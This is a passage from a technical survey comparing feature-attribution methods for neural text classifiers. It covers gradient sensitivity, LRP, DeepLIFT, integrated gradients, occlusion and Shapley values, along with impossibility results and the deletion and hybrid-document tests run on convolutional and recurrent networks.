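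The tests used seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In a prompt that began with "Passage", one Llama model gave the word's second token, "age", a negative score and ranked the ending of "Sentence" higher. Changing the word to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. This supports using the score to find awkward wording, though the tests covered very few prompts.

Shapley values are harder to apply when a model samples its answers at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that the usual guarantees assume the same input always gives the same output, and that whether they still hold depends on the implementation. Scoring the log-probability of one fixed answer avoids this randomness but still requires many runs. *TokenShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by calculating exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts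 from the most similar stored examples. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, so how accurately they explain the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

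## What separates sensitivity from decomposition

A sensitivity score describes how the output f would change if the input moved slightly. A decomposition divides either f(x) or its difference from a baseline output, f(x) − f(x′), among the input words. A derivative is therefore measured in output per unit of input, while a word's share in a decomposition is measured in the same units as the output.

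### Rates and amounts

Ancona and colleagues call methods of the first kind "local" and methods of the second kind "global", and explain the difference with two investments. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. Someone with money to spare should look at the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and put it into the second investment. Now suppose the person originally put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, but its total is correct.) The second investment has the higher sensitivity and the smaller contribution, and both rankings are right.

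Ancona and colleagues add that local and global attributions converge only when the model is linear. "Converge" cannot mean that the scores agree, because the investment model is linear and the two kinds of attribution rank its inputs in opposite orders. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the inputs gives the exact contributions. In a nonlinear model, the gradient at one point is not enough to calculate them.

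The example works better for money than for words, because a reviewer cannot add slightly more "good" to a sentence. Ancona and colleagues give adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, as a use for local attributions, but they usually prefer global attributions for explaining a prediction.

### Decompositions as modified gradients

Although the two kinds of score measure different things, several decompositions are closely related to the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient by multiplying the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path from an input to the output, then adding up the products. Ancona and colleagues showed that layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε-rule (ε-LRP) and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule do the same calculation but replace each slope with a different number. Here σ is an activation function, z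 is its input, and z̄ is the value of z when the network's input is the baseline.

| Method | Number used at each activation function | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) | Multiply by x |
| ε-LRP | σ(z) / z | Multiply by x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | Multiply by x − x′ |

The proof for ε-LRP works backwards through the network, treating ε as negligible:

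1. The output unit has relevance σ(z). The ε-rule gives its j-th input the share σ(z) · w_j x_j / z, which equals x_j times w_j · σ(z)/z. This is the input times a modified derivative.
2. Suppose unit i in some layer has relevance x_i m_i, where m_i is the modified derivative of the output with respect to x_i. The rule passes x_i m_i · w_ij x_j / z_i to its j-th input. Because x_i = σ(z_i), this equals x_j times m_i · w_ij · σ(z_i)/z_i.
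3. Adding up these shares over all units i gives x_j times the modified derivative for the layer below, so the same form holds all the way down to the input.

DeepLIFT already has this form, because its multipliers at the activation functions are the ratios in the table. A programmer can therefore compute either method with a few lines of code that override the slopes of the activation functions.

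For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 or 0, the same as its slope, so ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network. This is why the LRP scores for "good good film" vanished, like the gradient, when we wrote Model B's cap with a ReLU.

Arras and colleagues criticize some papers for describing LRP and gradient times input as equivalent without giving the conditions. The two are equivalent only when LRP uses the ε-rule with ε = 0 and the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max pooling. An LSTM does not meet the second condition, since it multiplies signals by gates and uses tanh and sigmoid functions. Suppose a word produces z = 2 in a tanh unit with no bias. The output is 0.96, and ε-LRP assigns all of it to the word. The slope there is only 0.07, so gradient times input assigns the word 0.14.

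ε-LRP also matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, because the baseline then sets every hidden unit to zero. A sigmoid breaks the second condition, since its value at 0 is 0.5. At z = 0.01, σ(z)/z is about 50, although the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave meaningless scores in networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that such large ratios were the cause.

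In tests, DeepLIFT was usually a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, but it failed where a network multiplies two signals. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) outputs 1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, while the version of DeepLIFT tested assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2. The error arises because the ordinary gradient of a product passes the product's full value to both factors.

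### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n is a test of whether the scores predict what happens when we remove n features together. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} R_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero).

An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if removing any n features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. This is completeness with a zero baseline when n is the total number of features, and the definition of occlusion when n is 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear. On a linear model, Σ a_i x_i + b, each method gives feature i the score a_i x_i, which is the amount the output falls when that feature is removed, so the scores add up for any set of features.

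Thephrase "good good film" illustrates the difficulty with other models. In Model B, removing one "good" leaves the output at 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires both copies to score 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires their scores to add up to 1. No pair of scores meets both requirements. The same conflict arises whenever the effect of removing two features together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

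This argument rules out interactions between features but allows some nonlinear models. For f = x₁² + x₂², occlusion and integrated gradients both assign each feature its own square, which satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient times input assigns twice the square, so it fails. Interactions therefore prevent occlusion and integrated gradients from satisfying Sensitivity-n, while gradient times input can also fail because of curvature.

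Since no method passes in general, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input and each n, up to about 80% of the features, they removed 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of their scores with the change in output. They averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs per dataset.

The text experiments used IMDB film reviews, cut or padded to 500 words, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 32-dimensional embeddings. One classifier had a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, and the other was an LSTM with 64 units. Both labelled 87.3% of the test reviews correctly. For the gradient-based methods, each word's score was the sum of the scores for its embedding dimensions. Occlusion set the word's whole vector to zero.

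On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues concluded that the network was nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. It was as accurate as the LSTM, so decent accuracy does not show that a classifier uses context. We also cannot use a network like this to find the best decomposition, because they all give equivalent scores. We can still use it to distinguish decomposition from squared-gradient sensitivity, which differ even in a linear model.

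On the LSTM, DeepLIFT's results diverged from those of integrated gradients, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using that version of DeepLIFT on networks with gates. Arras and colleagues consider these recurrent results "not conclusive", at least for methods such as LRP, because the comparison used the ordinary gradient to propagate relevance through the gates, which broke conservation. On this reading, the results reflect an unsuitable treatment of multiplication as much as they reflect the methods themselves.

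Outside recurrent networks, the comparison suggests that occlusion is best at finding the few most important features, while integrated gradients better captures the joint effect of many. Both methods measure effects relative to a baseline, but on an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle and occlusion did not. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

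### A difference of kind or of degree?

Many decompositions are gradients multiplied by something, so perhaps they are another form of sensitivity analysis, as Scholbeck and colleagues' broad definition implies. As the formula for occlusion showed, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all multiply the distance from a baseline by a gradient, and differ only in where they measure the gradient. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) supports a similar view by treating explanations as simple approximations of the model within some neighbourhood. It proves that an approximation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a large error in some other neighbourhood, unless the model itself is close to simple.

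Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give the inclusive view its best mathematical support. They consider any attribution method that is complete, linear, and gives zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, its scores must equal

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + the scores of a remainder R,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The argument has three steps:

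1. Expand f around the input as a constant, plus one linear term for each feature, plus the remainder R.
2. By linearity, attribute each of these terms separately and add up the results.
3. The term for feature i depends on no other feature, so feature i must receive its entire change, ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − x′_i). The constant does not change, so it contributes nothing.

If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the attribution method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder's scores have a length of at most LdM/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so every such method gives the same scores as gradient times the difference from the baseline.

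The bound is loose for text. A 20-word sentence has 6,000 embedding entries, which makes the bound 3,000LM. In a smoothed version of Model B, the gradient at "good good film" is practically zero, and the remainder makes up almost all of the decomposition. The theorem closely relates decompositions to the gradient only when the model is close to linear.

People who distinguish sensitivity from decomposition can answer with the investment example. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the step size makes no difference, but the ranking by sensitivity is still the reverse of the ranking by decomposition. This happens because multiplying the gradient by the distance from a baseline turns a rate into an amount.

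*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) formalizes this separation by defining two properties for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. A map of scores is "weakly dependent" on the input if it stays the same throughout each linear piece, as the gradient does. It is complete if one can recover the network's output f(x) from the scores and the input, whether by adding up the scores or in some other way.

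"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear networks, a map with one score per input cannot in general be both weakly dependent and complete. A weakly dependent map is constant within each linear piece of the network, and a complete map allows the output f(x) to be recovered from the map and the input. On a single piece, f(x) = w·x + b has D weights and one bias, where D is the number of inputs. A weakly dependent map has only D numbers to describe the whole piece, but recovering f everywhere on it requires D + 1.

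Their example is a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the following scores:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The output is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the larger contribution changes from x₂ to x₁. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive, though they make sense when read as shares of the output.

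We can check this with a sum of two separate functions that matches the example in both regions. The input x₁ adds 1 per unit up to 1 and 3 per unit after that, while x₂ adds 3 per unit up to 1 and 1 per unit after that. At (1.5, 1.5), x₁ has added 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and x₂ has added 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. These contributions are unambiguous because the inputs do not interact, yet the gradient is larger for x₁ (3) than for x₂ (1), even though x₂ contributed more.

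Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating f(kx) = kf(x) with respect to k at k = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x), so gradient times input is already complete. With biases, the same argument gives

f(x) = ∇_x f · x + ∇_b f · b.

The gradients and bias terms are constant on each linear piece, and together they account for the whole output. For "good good film" in Model B, written as 1 − max(0, 1 − s), the words score 0 and the leading constant scores 1. These scores add up exactly to the output, but they don't show which words mattered.

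The inclusive view accurately describes how people compute these scores, but it is a poor guide to interpreting them. A sensitivity score, which is a rate of change, and a decomposition score, which is a share of the output, can rank the same inputs in opposite orders even when both are computed exactly. Occlusion is a borderline case because it is both a sensitivity test and an attribution.

### Why a share does not predict a response

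A positive attribution does not reliably show that more of the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves this for integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

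If a model f has a single input of 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the input's score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes between 0 and 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope just below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Falls to 0.5 at 0.5, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If each model continues in a straight line past 1, the first two have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase. The first and third respond in the same way but have different scores.

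In the general theorem, a user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature moves within some range. For any decision rule, the worst-case rates of correctly accepting each description add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

The theorem makes two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour the user is considering near the input with simple linear pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. As in the table, the proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes the model elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

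Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. Their theorem shows that the scores alone cannot justify that conclusion. The proof extends to groups of features, such as the D entries of a word's vector. Suppose someone scores "good" against a padding baseline and wants to know what would happen if the review said "great" instead. The score compares "good" with padding, and the model's output for "great" could be almost anything.

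The theorem covers the worst case, which real models might rarely approach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

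Despite these results, a decomposition can still be correct as a decomposition, and the scores in the table are the correct differences from the baseline. The theorem does not cover gradient times input, which is not complete in general, or LRP, whose scores depend on how one writes the network.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can reveal how a model responds to sufficiently small changes in its input, while integrated gradients and SHAP cannot. How small the changes must be depends on the model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise sharply just beyond it. Later work has concentrated on this weakness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result to very general assumptions about the model, which suggests looking for narrower ones.

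*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) does this systematically. The paper starts with all the models a user considers possible and keeps those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Altering the function in a tiny region around a point can change the gradient there without changing the predictions on any finite sample. Limiting the steepness of the function does not help. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how quickly it can change. A linear model is the extreme case, where one prediction and one gradient determine the whole function. Adding wiggles to linear models makes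 the gradient uninformative again, even if the wiggles barely affect the output.

SHAP has the same problem with decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when their depth is limited. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. Their results cover tabular data, and they leave text and language models to future work. Their standard also requires certainty, so an explanation could fail it and still be a useful clue about networks people actually train.

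*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can then rely on different ones. This is a reason for caution in applying a ranking from one trained model to another, while Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model.

Another way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, this method will detect whether a feature matters, provided the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Testing a few word replacements takes only one run each.

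### Matching the score to the question

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions have meaning only relative to their assumptions, such as the baseline, the path and the rule for conserving relevance. They argue that papers should report these choices. Which choices make sense depends on the question a user wants to answer.

| Question about a prediction | Suitable score | What to watch for |
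|---|---|---|
| Which word's vector could change the output fastest if it moved slightly? | Squared gradient | Has no sign, and depends on the scale of the embedding dimensions |
| Which replacement words are worth trying? | Change in embedding times gradient | Only an estimate, so run the model on the best candidates |
| What would happen if this word were missing? | Occlusion | Depends on what fills the gap, and can miss redundant words |
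| How much of the difference from a baseline output belongs to each word? | Integrated gradients, or DeepLIFT in networks without gates | Changes with the baseline, and does not predict the effect of other changes |
| How much does a word add on average as the text fills up? | Shapley values | Needs many runs on incomplete texts |
| How did the output value pass back through this network's layers? | LRP | Depends on the propagation rules and on how one writes the network |
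| Do two words duplicate or reinforce each other? | Effect of removing both, compared with removing each | One score per word cannot show this |
| Does the output stay the same over a whole range of changes? | Repeated runs across that range | A gradient or share of zero is not enough |

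## Tests on convolutional and recurrent text classifiers

In the late 2010s, several research groups compared squared-gradient sensitivity with decomposition methods on networks that take word vectors as input. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real text, so most groups used a deletion test, in which they removed words in order of their scores and measured the change in the network's accuracy. Others built tasks where they knew, or could reasonably guess, which words should score highest.

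### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

For their 2016 newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 11,314 posts, using a widely used set of ready-made embeddings called word2vec. The network assigned 80.19% of 7,532 test posts to the right one of twenty topics. They then ran a deletion test on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words:

1. Score every word of the original post, with the score for the true topic as the target.
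2. If the network classified the post correctly, delete words starting with the highest-scoring one. If it misclassified the post, start with the lowest-scoring one. Deleting a word means setting its vector to zero.
3. Classify the post again after each deletion and record the accuracy.

For correctly classified posts, accuracy starts at 100% and should fall quickly, because the highest-scoring words should be the evidence for the true topic. For misclassified posts, accuracy starts at 0% and should rise, because the lowest-scoring words should be the ones that led the network to the wrong topic.

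LRP changed the accuracy fastest in both cases. The squared gradient beat random deletion on correctly classified posts but did worse than random deletion on misclassified ones.

Max pooling probably explains much of this. It gives a gradient of zero to every word outside the pairs with the highest responses, and deleting such a word usually changes nothing. A word with a large gradient belongs to at least one of those pairs, so deleting it removes something the network used, which makes high scores a better guide than chance.

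To correct a misclassification, the test must delete words that count against the true topic. If the word "ride" leads the network to file a post about space under motorcycles, LRP gives the word a negative score, so the test deletes it early. With the squared gradient, the test first deletes words that have no effect, whereas random deletion at least removes "ride" some of the time. In a follow-up paper, Arras and colleagues confirmed that the lowest sensitivity scores were mostly zeros.

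The follow-up paper repeated the test, with up to 50 deletions per post, on networks whose filters covered one, two or three neighbouring words. In an added version that depends only on high scores, Arras and her co-authors took misclassified posts, explained the network's wrong prediction, and deleted the words that supported it most. Deleting the words chosen by LRP again changed accuracy fastest. Networks with wider filters lost accuracy faster than the one that read single words, probably because deleting a word also disrupts the phrases around it.

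The main weakness of these experiments is that the task was easy to solve without context. The linear classifier on word counts scored 80.10%, almost as high as the network. Good results on such a task are weak evidence of how a method handles negation or word order.

#### Classifying posts by their weighted vectors

The follow-up paper also tested the scores without deleting anything. Arras and her co-authors used the score-weighted document vectors they had plotted in the first study to classify half the test posts by the topics of their nearest neighbours in the other half. In another version, they multiplied each embedding entry by its own score instead of using one score per word. The table gives the accuracy for the network with two-word filters.

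| Weights | One score per word | One score per embedding entry |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Squared gradient | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| TF-IDF | 68.2% | – |
| No weights | 62.1% | – |

Both methods did much better than the baselines, but LRP beat the squared gradient by less than one percentage point. The test is also partly circular because the scores explain the topic that the network predicted, so the weighted vectors can encode that prediction. The best results are close to the network's accuracy of about 80%.

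### Adding and subtracting numbers

In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues used a task in which each input's contribution is known. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of number pairs. Two of the pairs had a relevant number, n_a or n_b, as the first entry and zero as the second. The other pairs had zero as the first entry and a random number to ignore as the second. Some networks had to output the sum, n_a + n_b, and others the difference, n_a − n_b, so the correct scores are n_a and n_b for addition, and n_a and −n_b for subtraction.

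They trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 pairs and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 pairs. All the networks solved their task almost perfectly. The table shows the average correlation between each score and the number it belongs to. For subtraction, the second correlation should be −1. The last column shows the two relevant positions' share of the total score in the subtraction task, ignoring signs.

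| Method | Addition, n_a | Addition, n_b | Subtraction, n_a | Subtraction, n_b | Share on relevant positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, half and half | 0.290 | 0.515 | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
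| LRP, absolute | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

Four methods pass the addition test, but two of them, occlusion and contextual decomposition, fail the subtraction test. Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to store which number came first, and it uses its gates to do so. Arras and her co-authors suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximations inaccurate. They think occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and gave erratic outputs when one was missing. The three versions of LRP that assign part of the relevance to the gates fail both tests.

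Arras and her co-authors left out the squared gradient because it performed poorly. The derivatives of n_a − n_b are 1 and −1 whatever the two numbers are, so even for an ideal network, the squared gradient would always be 1 for both numbers. These are the correct sensitivities, but they cannot correlate with anything because they never vary.

The task suits gradient times input because the function to learn is linear and has no constant term. Arras and her co-authors call the test necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails it is hard to trust on a larger network, where even a method that passes may still fail.

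### Deleting words from film reviews

In a 2017 paper, Arras and her co-authors also ran deletion tests on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions. The model sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and gets 46.3% of them right. The researchers deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. As with the newsgroup posts, LRP did best, and deleting the words with the lowest squared gradients from misclassified sentences was less effective than deleting words at random. The version of LRP that shares out the biases to make conservation exact did slightly worse than the version that lets the biases absorb relevance.

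The 2019 paper compared more methods on the same network and sentences, deleting up to three words. It reports the results on a scale where 0 is the average change in accuracy from random deletion and 100 is the change from deleting words by their occlusion scores, computed from the probability of the true class:

score = 100 × (change for the method − change for random deletion) / (change for occlusion − change for random deletion).

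For example, if random deletion lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion lowered it by 50, a method that lowered it by 24 points would score 35. A negative score means the method did worse than random deletion.

| Method | Highest-scored words, correctly classified sentences | Lowest-scored words, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
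| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half and half | −3 | 3 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

Arras and colleagues chose occlusion for the top of the scale because it works much like the test, by removing words and observing the prediction. LRP, which needs only a single backward pass, came close to occlusion on the highest-scored words. However, the standard deviations in that column are as large as 16, so the differences among the top four methods mean little.

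LRP got only 49 on the lowest-scored words, probably because it explained only the score of the true class. To correct a misclassified sentence, the true class has to score higher than the others, and the probability depends on the scores of all the classes. Occlusion did no better than LRP when it also used only the true class's score.

The four versions of LRP differ only in how they treat multiplication, yet their scores on the highest-scored words range from −3 to 97, a wider spread than the gap between the squared gradient and the best decomposition. The results therefore support LRP with one particular gate rule, rather than decomposition methods in general.

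The methods also rank differently in the two 2019 tests. Occlusion failed at subtraction but defines the top of the scale here. Gradient times input passed both arithmetic tests but scored only 66 on the film reviews.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues criticised deletion tests because they feed the network broken sentences. In 2018 they proposed two tests that leave every sentence intact. The first uses "hybrid documents":

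1. Split newsgroup posts or Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffle the sentences, and join them in groups of ten.
2. Let the network classify each hybrid document.
3. Find the highest-scoring word for the predicted class.
4. Count a hit if this word comes from a post or review that belongs to that class.

The second test uses sentences from Wikipedia. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", not with the nearer noun "editor". When the network predicts correctly, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest.

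Poerner and her co-authors trained five types of network for the first test and four for the second. The table gives hit rates for an LSTM in each task and for a convolutional network on the newsgroup posts. They used the length of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as the squared length.

| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Verb agreement, LSTM |
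|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 67% | 79% | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 89% | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 89% | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 74% | 82% | 60% | 86% |
| LRP | 91% | 89% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 89% | 78% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 89% | 83% | 67% |
| Random word | 70% | 21% | 22% | 27% |

Yelp has only two classes, so choosing a word at random is correct 70% of the time, slightly more often than choosing the word with the longest gradient. On the newsgroup posts, gradient length does barely better than chance with an LSTM but works fairly well with a convolutional network. In the verb test, always choosing the word just before the verb is correct 66% of the time, which is also better than gradient length.

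LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods, finding the verb's subject 85% to 91% of the time in all four types of network. Both followed the rule from Arras's group, which treats the gates of recurrent networks as fixed weights. LIMSSE, Poerner's variant of LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random snippets of one to six words. It did best on most of the hybrid documents but often failed to find the subject, because short snippets cannot capture a dependency between distant words.

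About 20,000 of the network's verb predictions were wrong, so the subject was not the expected answer in those cases. Poerner and her co-authors instead counted a hit if the highest-scoring word was a noun with the predicted grammatical number. The hit rate was 52% to 63% for LRP, 9% to 19% for gradient length, and about 12% for a random word.

For the newsgroup LSTM, taking the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding improved on gradient length far more than integration did. The dot product, which supplies a sign and takes the word's own vector into account, raised the hit rate from 25% to 59%. Replacing the gradient at the text with the average gradient along the path from a zero baseline, while still using the vector's length, raised it only to 26%. Doing both, which is integrated gradients, gave 60%.

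This was unexpected, because integration should help with saturation. Poerner and colleagues suspected that the values in an LSTM's memory grow so large that they saturate its final activation function. Gradient times input gave better results (79%) on the GRU, a recurrent network that keeps these values between −1 and 1. The researchers suggested that 50 steps might have been too few to approximate the integral for the LSTM.

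Neither test has a perfect answer key. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and her co-authors therefore advise against taking the absolute hit rates literally but consider the comparison between methods valid. Both tests also check only the highest-scoring word.

They preferred these imperfect answers to human judgments, which may reflect what people attend to instead of what the network uses. In the newsgroup data, for example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. LRP marked it as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then removed the questions. The network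 still chose the same answer 64% of the time. A correct explanation of that network would often give the question little weight, which a human judge would probably mark as a mistake.

### Removing embedding dimensions and filters

*Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2018) also avoided deleting words. They trained a convolutional network to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews and removed parts of its internal representation instead. They compared LRP with the signed derivative.

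Setting the 150 embedding dimensions with the highest LRP scores to zero reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 2.1%, compared with 96.4% when the dimensions were chosen by their derivatives and 92.7% when they were chosen at random. On negative reviews, however, LRP did worse than random removal, with accuracy staying at 95.7% compared with 92.4%. Removing seven filters instead of embedding dimensions gave similar results for the two methods, with accuracies of 59.7% for LRP and 63.0% for the derivative, compared with 99.3% for random removal.

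The difference between dimensions and filters makes sense because an embedding entry can be negative, and then a positive derivative means the entry lowered the output. If filter outputs cannot be negative, as in the newsgroup network, the sign of the derivative is also the sign of the contribution. The study did not test squared gradients, so it is weak evidence about them.

### Objections to the comparison

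Ju and her co-authors object that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. Deleting a single word and measuring the change in the prediction gives that word's occlusion score. On this view, the test measures how closely a method agrees with occlusion, not whether the method is faithful to the network.

Ju and colleagues compared three methods on film reviews. Occlusion deletes each word, the input marginalisation of Kim and colleagues averages over plausible replacements, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the text with padding. The table shows scores for three ways of changing the text in the test, and higher scores are better.

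| Change made in the test | Occlusion | Input marginalisation | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with plausible ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* similarly argues that a method that zeroes out tokens inside a language model should, in theory, set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure the change in probability.

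That limit does not always hold when a test removes several words. For "good good film" in Model B, occlusion does not show which two words to delete, while integrated gradients correctly identifies both copies of "good". Even so, the resemblance is a good reason to give little weight to small differences between methods in a deletion test.

Testing by word deletion does not explain away the squared gradient's poor results. LRP does not delete words, yet it nearly matched occlusion on the film reviews. Poerner et al. deleted no words in their tests, and gradient length still came last or close to last in most of them.

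Other tests without deletion can rank the methods differently. In the translation test by Zaman and Belinkov, gradient length scored 0.57, Shapley values 0.23 and occlusion 0.15, though that test seems to favour unsigned scores. Ju and her co-authors warn that a network may process two similar texts differently, and a faithful method should then give them different scores.

#### Signs and developers

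The squared gradient has no sign, which puts it at a disadvantage when the lowest-scored words are deleted first. Its results on that test follow from this known property of the formula and are little evidence of how well it ranks words. Deleting the highest-scored words first is a fairer test, but signs still matter because a word that strongly opposes the prediction can have a large gradient. Arras and her co-authors did not run their deletion tests with the absolute values of the LRP scores, which would have shown how much of LRP's lead comes from its signs. Still, someone looking for the evidence behind a prediction needs to distinguish words that support it from words that oppose it, so the lack of a sign is a defect for that purpose.

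Müller and Samek, who helped introduce LRP, also co-authored all four of the papers by Arras discussed here. Developers know how to get the best from their own method and may choose tests that suit it. Poerner's group in Munich was independent and reached similar conclusions on different tasks, though it adapted its LRP code from Arras's and was also promoting its own method. Ancona and colleagues, also independent, got poor results for LRP on an LSTM, but they used a different rule for the gates. The independent results therefore support the low ranking of gradient length more strongly than they support any general advantage of LRP.

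#### Grading sensitivity on another question

A more basic objection is that these tests evaluate sensitivity scores on something derivatives do not measure. Arras and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that LRP and the squared gradient have "different objectives".

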